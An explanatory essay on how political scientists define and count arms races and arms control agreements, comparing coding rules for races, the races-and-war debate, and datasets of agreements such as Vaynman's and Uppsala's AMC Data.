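# Counting arms races and arms control agreements, and why agreements are rare

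## What arms control is, and what a count of it needs

Political scientists mostly use the term "arms race" for a period in which two rival states enlarge or improve their forces unusually fast, in competition with each other. Sometimes the two negotiate limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, but usually they seem not to. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arms control "exceedingly rare historically". How rare it is depends a good deal on what a researcher counts as an agreement, and as an occasion when there could have been one.

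SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that compiles the most widely used figures, puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, which is 2.5 percent of the world's economic output, or $352 per person. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row, to the highest total the institute has recorded. The United States spent $954 billion and China an estimated $336 billion. Saving a twentieth of the world total would free more money than Germany, the fourth-largest spender, spent that year. No treaty could save all of it, because the total includes the cost of wars already under way (Ukraine alone spent about 40 percent of its GDP on its military) and a good part of the rest has nothing to do with any arms race.

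### What belongs under the name

Most scholars start from the definition of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on why adversaries sign arms control agreements, quotes it as the most generally accepted definition. It covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that is meant to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. The definition is based on purpose and does not require a treaty or a reduction in weapons.

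Schelling and Halperin were deliberately broad because they wanted something that enemies might do while they remained enemies. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), the book came out of discussions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960. The Eisenhower administration's talks on nuclear testing and surprise attack had failed, and Washington and Moscow were both offering plans for complete disarmament, with the steps in an order they knew the other side would refuse.

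This was an unusual goal at the time. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that in the late 1950s anyone who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked sounding "soft on Communism". Schelling and Halperin went further and argued that the two sides had common interests even in military policy, where most people thought the conflict was sharpest. Their main example was surprise attack. If striking first gives a great advantage, each side may attack because it expects the other to, even though both would prefer peace. Both are therefore safer if neither side's missiles are easy to destroy on the ground.

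The surprise-attack case also separates arms control from disarmament, which means reducing or abolishing weapons. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, take the distinction from the theorist Hedley Bull, who defined arms control as restraint that states exercise internationally over their armaments policy. This restraint can apply to the character, development and use of weapons as well as their number. Two states might even agree to build more of some weapon, if the new ones would survive a first strike and so make a crisis less dangerous. Schelling conceded in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) that the level of armament need not fall. Donald Brennan, the mathematician who guest-edited *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus* from the same Cambridge circle, gave the example of a ban on weapon tests, which limits arms without removing any.

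Non-proliferation is the effort to keep a weapon away from states that do not yet have it. Larsen and Wirtz include it in the broadest sense of arms control, and Vaynman counts the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as an arms control agreement. That choice is defensible, but most members of the treaty have never raced anyone for nuclear weapons, so their signatures are little evidence of how races end. Limits on the use of weapons, which Vaynman also counts, raise a similar problem. A ban on firing gas shells may leave the stockpiles in place, and the race to build them up can go on. Vaynman's definition also includes the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany. Someone who asks how often rivals agree to stop racing probably does not have an imposed treaty in mind.

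Some restraint is never written down. Brennan regarded the non-use of gas in the Second World War as a tacit arms control measure, though he admitted in a footnote that many of his colleagues would keep the term for explicit agreements. Vaynman, who had to assemble a list, requires a written text. This seems the right choice for counting, since a researcher cannot look up an unwritten understanding, but the count will miss some of the cooperation that Schelling and Halperin had in mind.

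Written agreements also differ greatly in importance. In 1960 the agreement to keep weapons and forces out of Antarctica was the only arms control measure that Washington and Moscow had both formally accepted, and Brennan thought it "rather insubstantial". In a simple tally, it counts as much as the INF Treaty.

### Why rarity is a puzzle

The puzzle comes from an argument about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observed that fighting always brings losses to both sides, so both would have done better to reach the same settlement without it. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two governments could not find a bargain that both preferred, not just why one of them might expect to gain from fighting.

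A little algebra shows that such bargains exist. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability *p*, and whoever won, A would lose *a* and B would lose *b* from the fighting itself. By fighting, A can expect *p* − *a* and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Any peaceful division that gives A more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b* is therefore better for both. Such a division exists as long as fighting causes any loss. If the odds are even and each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of the territory's value, both do better with any division that gives A between 40 and 60 percent. The argument assumes that the parties can divide the territory and that neither enjoys a gamble. Fearon thought the argument left two explanations for war. States may have private information about their strength or resolve, and good reasons to bluff about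 it. Or they may face a commitment problem, where a bargain would suit both today but one would have an incentive to break it later.

Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to arming. Weapons change what a state could win by fighting, and therefore what it can demand without fighting. If both sides spend the same amount and the odds stay even, the division of the territory doesn't change and both are poorer. If one side would outbuild the other, the weaker side could concede in advance what it would have lost in the race, and both could save the money they would have spent on weapons. They find arming more puzzling than war because war is rare and arming is everywhere.

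This may overstate the waste, because some arming makes states safer. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two equal states that decide each period whether to build another unit of arms and whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. Neither state is safe while the other could reach that ratio by building one more unit when its rival builds none. So if conquest is tempting enough and the states care enough about the future, both keep building until one extra unit would no longer be enough for a successful attack. They stop at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1). If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms, both stop at three units, because a state that builds a fourth has a ratio of only 1.33. If an attacker needs only 1.1 times the defender's arms, both stop at eleven.

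The race in this model ends without any agreement, which matters for a count because a race without a treaty need not have ended in war or bankruptcy. An agreement could still help if it let each state see the other's preparations sooner. The level at which the states stop arming depends on how much one can build before its rival reacts, so with earlier warning both could stop at a lower level and spend less. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, adds a reason why spending can grow. Spending on deterrence makes peace worth less to a state, so attacking becomes more attractive by comparison, and its rival must arm further to deter it.

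Whether rivals can stop at a lower level of arms therefore depends on verification, which means establishing whether the other side is keeping its word. A state can monitor a rival unilaterally, without its help, through spies, satellites and intercepted signals. Cooperative monitoring, such as factory inspections, on-site sensors and declarations of what a state owns, needs the watched state's permission. The most familiar explanation for the scarcity of agreements, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, seems incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its good faith could let the other side in. Coe and Vaynman explain the scarcity by arguing that inspectors who can see enough to prove compliance may also see secrets that would be useful in a war.

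Some scholars and officials would see nothing puzzling in the rarity of arms control, since it offers a state little if security always depends on having the advantage, or on defences good enough to make agreements unnecessary. Vaynman does not try to settle that dispute and assumes that mutual restraint can benefit both sides. This assumption affects how one interprets a low rate of agreement, because we cannot tell from the rate alone whether rivals keep missing bargains or had few available.

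### Turning "rare" into a rate

Calculating how often arms control agreements happen requires a count of agreements (the numerator), a count of the occasions when an agreement could have happened (the denominator), and a rule for matching agreements to occasions. The result is a base rate, or how often an agreement occurred in a defined set of past cases. It could be a reasonable starting point for forecasting a new agreement, whether on missiles or on the most capable AI models.

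Researchers who study conflict usually work with pairs of states, called dyads. A dyad observed for one year is a dyad-year, so France and Germany from 1900 to 1909 are ten dyad-years. Most dyads have no military quarrel. A rivalry is a dyad whose members treat each other as military threats over a long period. It can last for decades, with an arms race in only some of those decades or in none.

A hypothetical example has ten rivalries among twenty states, with no state in more than one. Each rivalry lasts twenty years, which gives 200 dyad-years. Four of the ten pairs never race, four race once and two race twice, so there are eight races. Each race lasts five years. Governments make ten attempts at arms control, counting proposals as well as negotiations, and four of these end in a signed agreement. One pair signs two agreements during a single race. Another pair signs the third agreement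 three years after its only race ends. The fourth agreement keeps troops out of a border strip between two states that never raced.

| What one asks | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many agreements were there per race? | 4 ÷ 8 | 0.5 |
| In what share of races did the racers sign something during the race? | 1 ÷ 8 | 12.5% |
| In what share did they sign during the race or within five years of its end? | 2 ÷ 8 | 25% |
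| What share of attempts succeeded? | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| What share of rivalries ever produced an agreement? | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| How many agreements were there per dyad-year? | 4 ÷ 200 | 0.02 |

All six answers correctly describe the same invented history. Someone could use them to call arms control common, since four attempts in ten succeed, or rare, since a pair of rivals signs an agreement once in fifty years.

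The success rate per attempt is high partly because governments choose when to try. Rivals who think an agreement is hopeless propose nothing, so they are left out of the denominator. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If only five of the ten attempts reached negotiations, a researcher who counts only negotiations will report a success rate of 80 percent.

The rate per dyad-year looks tiny mostly because a year is short. If a pair of rivals had an independent 2 percent chance of signing each year, its chance of signing at least once in twenty years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, which is close to the three rivalries in ten that did sign. The choice of dyads matters far more. Twenty states form 190 pairs, or 3,800 dyad-years over twenty years. Dividing the same four agreements by that total lowers the rate to about one in a thousand, because nearly all the pairs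 it includes had no reason to arm against each other.

The effect of the matching rule is harder to see. One race produced two agreements and the other seven produced none while they lasted, so dividing four agreements by eight races wrongly suggests that half of all races produce one. Whether the agreement signed three years after a race belongs to that race is a judgement, and moving the cut-off from zero years to five doubles the rate. Treaties with many members distort the rate more. If all twenty states also signed a convention against poison gas, the list of agreements would grow by only one, but all ten rivalries would then have produced an agreement, and the 30 percent in the table would become 100. A researcher could fairly reply that the convention should count only for rivals who were racing in gas, but that adds a rule about subject matter and requires another judgement in every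 case.

It also helps to ask what the rate is low in comparison with. The eight races fill 40 of the 200 dyad-years, and two agreements fall within them, a rate of 5 percent a year. The other 160 dyad-years contain the other two agreements, or 1.25 percent a year. So in this example an agreement is four times as likely in a year of racing as in a quieter one, even though seven races in eight pass without one. (Both of the signatures in racing years came from the same pair of states, and with numbers this small one stubborn foreign minister could have reversed the comparison.)

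The 12.5 percent in the table comes closest to measuring how often racing states agree to stop. Even that is a generous estimate, because the pair that signed twice during its race may have limited its battleships but kept building submarines.

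## Identifying arms races in military spending and personnel data

The invented history in the last section had its eight races already marked. For real history, a researcher has to decide from yearly figures on budgets and soldiers whether and when two states were racing. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, found 71 races between 1816 and 1993. Of the published lists, theirs comes closest to what is needed to calculate a base rate. Such a list depends heavily on the rules used to identify races. For Greece and Turkey, some researchers found that both countries built up their forces at the same time in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, while others examined the pair's whole history and found no such period.

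### Richardson's equations

Most of this work descends from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the two for an arms race between countries A and B as:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

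Here *x* is A's level of arms, *y* is B's, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. A arms faster the more arms B has (the reaction term, *ky*) and slower the more A already has, because arms are a burden (the "fatigue" term, *ax*). The constant *g* stands for A's grievances, which push it to arm regardless of what B does. The second equation describes B in the same way.

Arms stop changing when *x* = (*kh* + *bg*)/(*ab* − *kl*), with a matching expression for *y*. The two countries settle at that level if *ab* is larger than *kl*, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction, but never settle if *kl* is larger. For example, two identical countries with a fatigue coefficient of 0.2, a reaction coefficient of 0.1 and a grievance of 5 both level off at 50 units of arms. If the reaction coefficient is 0.3 instead, their arms grow without limit, at a rate that approaches 10 percent a year.

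The useful part of the model for identifying arms races is its reaction coefficients, *k* and *l*. A researcher who could estimate them could define a race as any period in which both were clearly above zero. Occasionally a government more or less announces its coefficient, as Britain did before 1914 with its policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, but usually the researcher has only the budgets. Richardson found that the spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and took this as support for the model.

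Smith explains that different processes can produce the same curve. Budgets would also grow exponentially if each country's generals and arms manufacturers won a fixed percentage increase every year regardless of what the enemy did, or if both countries were reacting to a third. Estimating the coefficients properly takes a long series of data, and the estimates change with the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the other variables in the equation. India and Pakistan were among the better cases, with a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Smith finds limited evidence in the literature as a whole for stable equations of this kind. Richardson may not have expected them to be stable, since he described them as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

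Researchers who wanted a list of arms races therefore mostly stopped trying to measure how states reacted to each other and looked for pairs of states whose forces grew unusually fast at the same time. Many now call this a mutual military buildup and reserve "arms race" for a narrower set of cases. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who studied Greece and Turkey from 1828 onward, define an arms race as a mutual buildup in which the two governments are known to have been competing with each other. This excludes buildups that happened at the same time by coincidence. Budget figures don't show motives, so on this view historians can use them only to identify which years to examine.

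### From yearly figures to a list

Researchers must first decide which pairs of states to examine, and early studies began with disputes. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, took serious disputes between major powers and checked whether an arms race had preceded each one. This is a reasonable way to study how disputes turn into wars, but it leaves out arms races that deterred disputes. If two states arm and frighten each other into keeping the peace, they have no dispute and so never enter the data.

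Gibler and colleagues addressed this problem by looking for races first, in all the years of a rivalry, whether or not a dispute followed. Their dataset therefore lists races, each with two states, a first year and a last year. Peacesciencer, a software package for conflict researchers, distributes it in that form. The earlier datasets list disputes and note whether a race preceded each one. Because a single race can precede several disputes or none, those datasets don't show how many races there were, and a researcher who wants to match races to arms control agreements needs a list of races.

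The choice of pairs also depends on what counts as a rivalry. Researchers who follow Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl identify rivals mainly by their behaviour, above all by frequent military disputes. Others can replicate this method, but it becomes circular if the aim is to explain disputes. Gibler and colleagues used "strategic rivals", a category based on whether leaders regarded each other as enemies. This avoids the circularity but requires more judgement from the coder.

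Researchers also have to decide whether to measure military spending, the number of people in the armed forces, or both. The usual source for both is the National Material Capabilities series of the Correlates of War Project, now in its seventh version, which records them for each state by year. The two can move in different directions, for example when a government replaces conscripts with expensive aircraft.

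The rules differ most in their threshold for a race. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each power's spending, took the rate of growth before the dispute, and multiplied the two powers' rates together. He took a high product to indicate a race, but the product can also be high when only one side is arming quickly. If one state's spending grows by 30 percent and the other's by 3 percent, the product is 90, the same as if both grew by about 9.5 percent.

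Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 and could not reproduce Wallace's scores. He assessed each state separately. To count as an arms race, both states had to raise military spending by at least 8 percent a year over the three years before the dispute. Growth at that rate makes a budget 26 percent larger after three years.

Michael Horn's 1987 dissertation, *Arms Races and the International System*, compared a state's spending growth before a dispute with its own average growth from 1816 to 1980, instead of with a fixed percentage. To count as racing, the state had to exceed that average, and its spending had to grow faster in the second half of the run-up than in the first. The second condition comes from Richardson, who thought that a race with slowing growth might settle into a balance and that an accelerating one was dangerous. Horn tried run-ups of twelve years and six years.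 More than half of the twelve-year races ended in war, while the six-year races had no significant relationship with war. Horn also concluded that races were considerably rarer than others had thought.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, applied Diehl's and Horn's existing measures to the competing sets of disputes to find out how much of the disagreement came from the measures and how much from the cases.

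The rule behind the list of 71 looks a lot like Diehl's, with two additions. Steven Miller, who rebuilt the list with newer data, sets out the rule in *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* (2025). The two states must be rivals, and each must increase its spending or its personnel by at least 8 percent over the previous year, for at least three years. Historical evidence must also largely support the view that they were arming against each other. Counting either spending or personnel makes the test easier to pass, because a state that holds its budget steady can still qualify by enlisting more soldiers. The historical check, which makes the test stricter, is the only step in any of these rules meant to establish a motive, and the hardest for another researcher to repeat.

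A rule that requires growth on both sides in the same year also cuts off the beginning of many races, because one government often moves first and the other responds a year later. Miller often adds a year when one side starts earlier or stops later than the other. For this reason, Miller's version of the Spanish–Moroccan buildup of the early 1970s is a year longer than the original.

### One pair of budgets, two answers

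In this invented example, States A and B are rivals that historians agree were arming against each other, and each state's military spending has grown by 4 percent a year over the long run.

| Year | A's budget | A's growth | B's budget | B's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 80 | |
| 1 | 112 | 12.0% | 90 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 124 | 10.7% | 100 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 136 | 9.7% | 110 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 148 | 8.8% | 120 | 9.1% |
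| 5 | 160 | 8.1% | 130 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 172 | 7.5% | 140 | 7.7% |

This is an arms race under Gibler and colleagues' rule because both states exceed 8 percent in each of the first five years. The race ends in the sixth year, when both fall below 8 percent.

By Horn's rule, there was no race in the same six years. Both states pass the first test because their growth averages more than 9 percent, well above 4 percent. They fail the second because growth slowed between the first three years and the last three, from an average of 10.8 percent to 8.1 percent for A and from 11.2 percent to 8.4 percent for B.

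Neither government has slowed down. A adds 12 to its budget every year and B adds 10, and the percentages fall only because the budgets are getting bigger. A state that adds the same amount every year will eventually fall below any percentage threshold. The rules can also give different results in the other direction. If both budgets had grown by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 percent, against a long-run average of 3, Horn would have found a race and Gibler and colleagues would not.

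Horn's rule may be better for studying which arms races are dangerous, but it seems worse for studying arms control because it leaves out steady, expensive competitions, which rivals would have reason to limit.

The 8 percent threshold can also exclude large real buildups. According to HCSS, a security research institute in The Hague, China doubled its military spending from $120 billion in 2008 to $240 billion in 2018, an average increase of 7.2 percent a year. China may have passed the threshold in some years, but American spending fell for part of the decade, so a coder who used only budgets would probably not record a Chinese–American race in that period.

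### The argument over races and war

The long debate over whether arms races lead to war best shows how the coding of arms races can affect a study's findings. Four studies addressed roughly the same question, each by comparing disputes that followed a race or mutual buildup with disputes that did not.

| Study | Wars after a race | Wars without one | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 to 1 |
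| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 to 1 |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 to 1 |
| Miller (2025) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 to 1 |

Wallace published this result while the United States was debating the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union, and noted its implications for that debate. If four in five arms races really ended in war once a serious dispute arose, almost any treaty that stopped an arms race would be worth having.

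Much of the result came from the two world wars. Wallace split each of them into pairs of opponents, so a war between two alliances of three states can count as nine wars, all of them preceded by a race if all six states had been arming. One of the cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, years into the world war. Diehl used a different measure and selected cases differently, and found so small a difference in how often war occurred with and without a race that chance could easily explain it. Three of Diehl's thirteen race cases ended in war, compared with about two expected if races made no difference.

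Sample's figures in the table come from applying Diehl's measure to a much larger set of disputes involving major powers. If races had no effect, about six of the 53 disputes that followed a race should have become wars, but 14 did. A gap that large would occur by chance about three times in ten thousand, though this calculation treats all disputes as independent, and those between states drawn into the same world war are not. Sample found a positive relationship between races and war with either measure and any of the sets of disputes, and excluding the contested world-war pairs made little difference. She also found that many races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending without war were between countries that fought each other within five years.

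Miller's cases are confrontations between strategic rivals, and a confrontation counts as a war if at least 1,000 people died. The recoding is provisional, and Miller advises against using it uncritically. But the difference is again too large to attribute to chance.

Disputes are probably more likely to become wars after a mutual buildup, perhaps two or three times as likely. Wallace's 82 percent is not a believable estimate of the danger. In the three later studies, roughly three-quarters or more of the disputes that followed a race did not become wars, so a race without a treaty does not usually lead to war, at least not immediately. Most wars also began without a race. In Miller's data, 180 of the 200 wars had no mutual buildup before them, although in Wallace's only three of 26 lacked one. Richardson had found much earlier that historians mentioned an arms race for only ten of 84 wars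 between 1820 and 1929.

Races may not cause any of these wars, since hostility may lead rivals both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to work out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to do so with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes. They found that races made both more likely and did not improve deterrence. In later work, Sample found the link to war among major powers only before 1945. Nuclear weapons may have changed the effect of racing, but much else changed in 1945 too.

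### When rivals race

In 2011, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl turned to arms races within rivalries, asking in their article's title whether races are "just part of the game". If they are, a race is one episode in a longer quarrel. Rider examined what starts these episodes in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013). Like Coe and Vaynman, he starts from the puzzle that racing is wasteful, so states should prefer to settle beforehand. He treats a race as a costly way for each rival to learn what the other can and will do. Races should then be most likely where the stakes are high and each side is unsure of the other. Rider's tests support this. He found races most likely in rivalries over territory and early in new leaders' tenure.

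Severe hostility does not seem to be enough to produce an arms race. Greece and the Ottoman Empire fought three wars and had 14 military disputes from 1866 to 1924, yet Nioutsikos and colleagues found only one mutual buildup, from 1910 to 1913. They suggest that the two states' budgets seldom rose together because both had other enemies to arm against and both went through defaults.

Their method partly explains the low number. They reasoned that a state in a bitter rivalry routinely spends heavily, so a coder should look for growth above that state's norm for that phase of the rivalry. They calculated each state's average growth for each phase, divided the years into groups of three, and recorded a buildup when both states' growth exceeded their averages in most years of a group. When they dropped the averages and accepted any sustained growth on both sides, the same 59 years contained three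 clusters of buildups instead of one, and between 40 and 57 percent of the disputes began during them.

After 1957 the choice of measure matters almost as much. About half of the disputes between Greece and Turkey began during a mutual buildup when buildups are measured by total military spending. The share is 70 to 80 percent when they are measured by spending per soldier, which is meant to capture better training and equipment.

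### Buildups that are not races

Coincidence is the most obvious source of false races. Greece and Turkey both built up their forces at times between 1930 and 1956, when they were on decent terms and had no military disputes with each other. They were responding to the approach of the Second World War and then to the early Cold War. Using a threshold alone would count these buildups as an arms race. Requiring the states to be rivals excludes this case, but it works less well for a pair like Greece and the Ottoman Empire, whose strategic rivalry lasted from 1827 to 1930. Over a century, two rivals' budgets will sometimes rise together for unrelated reasons.

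Military spending and personnel grow fastest during war, so a careless coder will record the mobilisation for a war as the race that led to it. The list of 71 includes a race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944, when the two were already fighting. Miller removes it, and ends several races before the First World War at the point where the war was under way. Growth after a war can also mislead, because an army that has just lost or demobilised starts from a low base, and ordinary rebuilding looks like rapid growth. In the mid-1920s, Greece and Turkey were both rebuilding after their war of 1919 to 1922, and the looser of the two methods above detects a short mutual buildup. Relations were tense at the time, so this might have been a small race.

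Sometimes only one side was arming. The list of 71 includes a race between Somalia and Ethiopia in the 1970s. Ethiopia was clearly mobilising, but Miller found only one year of comparable growth for Somalia, 1974, and dropped the case. The list also splits the race between the two First World War alliances into several races between pairs of their members. A calculation of agreements per race should probably not treat these as independent chances to reach an agreement.

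### Poor figures, and races that budgets miss

These rules depend on accurate spending figures, and the figures are often wrong. Russia's official military budget fell by 20 percent in 2017, which would end a Russian buildup under any of the rules. But HCSS reports that a significant part of Russian military spending is scattered through other sections of the budget, and that spending had risen slightly once those items were included. Inflation also distorts the figures, because a budget that grows by 8 percent while prices rise by 10 percent buys less than it did the year before.

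Small measurement errors can make a rule with a sharp cut-off unreliable. Suppose the rule requires growth above 8 percent in each of three years for both rivals, and a researcher measures 9 percent in all six cases, with a typical error of four percentage points in each figure. The chance that true growth exceeded 8 percent in any given case is then about 60 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that it did so in all six is about 5 percent. The two states were very likely arming quickly, but the data can't establish that they met the rule.

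*Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) makes this problem easier to handle. Its Global Military Spending Dataset combines many published series and treats each as an imperfect measurement of a true figure that nobody observes directly. A statistical model then estimates the true figure, fills gaps, and attaches a margin of error to every value. Repeating an earlier study of why states spend what they do with these estimates produced an effect of economic growth five times larger than before, and an effect of having a democratic ally three times larger. With margins of error available, a coder could give each candidate race a probability instead of a yes or no. The list of 71 races, which dates from 2005, has no such margins.

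Better figures would still miss races in quality, in which rivals buy better weapons but not necessarily more of them. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own, but the Ottoman ships would arrive first, and the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, began to seriously consider attacking before they arrived. Then the First World War began, and Britain took the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. The two countries' budgets would contain some trace of the orders, but not of the delivery dates that nearly caused a war.

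Rivals can also race with different weapons. Smith's example is the old contest between castle builders and makers of siege equipment, in which neither side was trying to have more of what the other had. A contest over the most capable AI models might hardly appear in military budgets, because private companies would pay for much of it.

One remedy is to record the weapons themselves. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender 2025) tracks which states had adopted each of 29 technologies, from small arms to armed drones, between 1816 and 2023. The version of the data in *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) covers 31, including ballistic missiles. Researchers can use these data to look for rivals that acquired the same weapon within a few years of each other, even if their budgets barely changed. But the year a state first had tanks doesn't show how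 many it later built. New weapons also eventually spread to nearly every state, so two rivals that adopt one at about the same time may only be keeping up with the rest of the world.

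## Listing the agreements that were concluded

Governments sign arms control agreements on a known date and usually publish the text, so agreements should be easier to list than arms races, which researchers have to infer from budgets. Still, Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, while researchers at Uppsala University list 128 since 1817. The eighteenth century can explain little of this difference, because such agreements were very rare then. Most of it seems to come from decisions about which texts count as arms control and which count as separate agreements.

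### The main lists

An earlier version of Vaynman's collection, the Adversarial Agreements Dataset, covered 1816 to 2007 and was used in Vaynman's 2014 doctoral dissertation. The oldest entry in the current version is probably the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713, in which France promised to demolish the fortifications of Dunkirk. For each agreement, Vaynman records who took part and how the parties were to check on each other, ranging from no provision at all to self-reporting to on-site inspections. The dataset averages about seven agreements a decade, which by Vaynman's comparison makes arms control only somewhat more frequent than war between states.

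The Uppsala list, AMC Data, comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. According to the Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the first version came out in June 2024 and a second, with more agreements, in June 2025. The list is still growing, which may explain part of the gap between its total and Vaynman's. Separate files describe the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, their verification arrangements and the links between agreements. A 2024 codebook defines the variables. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40 percent of the 128 agreements have no provision for oversight.

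Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists the arms control agreements proposed after 1945, including the failed ones that most lists leave out. It gives dates of signature and entry into force for the agreements that reached those stages.

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) has the shortest list and the strictest rule for inclusion. It lists 22 agreements since the end of the First World War that put a legally binding limit on some part of the conventional (non-nuclear, non-chemical and non-biological) forces of European rivals. Lippert counts the United States and Canada as European because they belong to NATO. The 22 include the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990, and lesser-known texts such as the convention on the Åland Islands in the Baltic.

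At the other extreme, Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, in *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, collected 303 agreements and organisations that joined pairs of rivals between 1945 and 2006. A confidence-building measure is a step that makes surprise attack or misunderstanding less likely, whether or not anyone gives up weapons. Their manual is a good model for other compilers because they cite the treaty article that decided each measure's coding, and a senior team member reviewed every decision that required interpretation.

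Two older studies also cover the nineteenth century. One, the University of Rochester thesis *Arms control agreements*, covers 1816 to 1987 and separates "war" treaties, which set humanitarian rules for fighting, from "peace" treaties, which control the level and quality of armaments. Military spending tended to fall shortly before a peace treaty and rise shortly before a war treaty, so a researcher who pooled the two kinds might find no pattern.

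Koubi (1994), in *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements*, extended the period to 1992 and found that states tended to agree on arms limits when a buildup was already slowing. This makes it hard to match agreements to races, because a race that is counted as ending in the year growth drops below 8 percent may be over before the rivals sign a treaty. Koubi also found that military spending did not stay lower beyond the short run after agreements, although international conflict became less frequent. Better relations may have led to both the agreements and the decline in conflict.

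The table compares the lists. The catalogue records for Kreps's data and for the Rochester thesis give no totals.

| Dataset | Period | Number | What qualifies | Unit and main variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaynman | From 1713 | About 225 | Written restraint between actual or potential adversaries, including imposed terms | Agreements, also arranged by pairs of states; parties, monitoring provisions, signature |
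| Alva Myrdal Centre (AMC Data, version 2) | 1817–2021 | 128 | Arms control and disarmament agreements | Agreements and their member countries; weapons covered, verification, signature, ratification, withdrawal |
| Kreps | From 1945 | – | Arms control agreements that were proposed, signed or not | Agreements; dates of signature and entry into force |
| Lippert | From 1918 | 22 | Legally binding limits on conventional forces between rivals in Europe | Agreements; national limits, demilitarised areas, delegation to outside bodies, great-power rivalry, success |
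| *Arms control agreements* | 1816–1987 | – | Humanitarian rules for war, and limits on arms | Treaties; military spending and disputes before and after |
| Bernauer and colleagues | 1945–2006 | 303 | Formal security agreements and organisations that include both members of a rivalry | Dyad-years; a five-level score, bilateral or multilateral, regional or global |

### Why the totals differ

Victors often write limits on the loser's forces into a peace treaty. Vaynman includes such terms, and they also qualify under Lippert's rule. After the First World War the Allies made separate treaties with Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire, and after the Second World War with Italy, Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria and Finland, all with military clauses. One compiler could reasonably count these as ten agreements, another as two settlements, and a third, who wanted only limits that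 both sides had chosen, as none.

Demilitarised zones, from which the parties exclude some or all military forces, also tend to follow wars. The Korean Armistice of 1953 created one between North and South Korea, and the peace treaty of 1979 created another between Egypt and Israel. Vaynman counts such agreements. A zone may well prevent a war, because armies that are kept apart are less likely to start shooting by accident. But Lippert points out that it lets the rest of each side's forces grow. Two states with such a zone could therefore continue an arms race.

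A hotline limits even less. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy lists the agreement in its *Table of Arms Control, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Instruments and Regimes* as a confidence- and security-building measure. Vaynman treats such measures as arms control, but Lippert excludes them.

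A broad definition of an agreement can produce a much larger count. The 303 entries of Bernauer and colleagues comprise 187 bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations, including NATO and the East African Community. Without the organisations, the list still has 248 treaties from 62 years, more than Vaynman found in three centuries.

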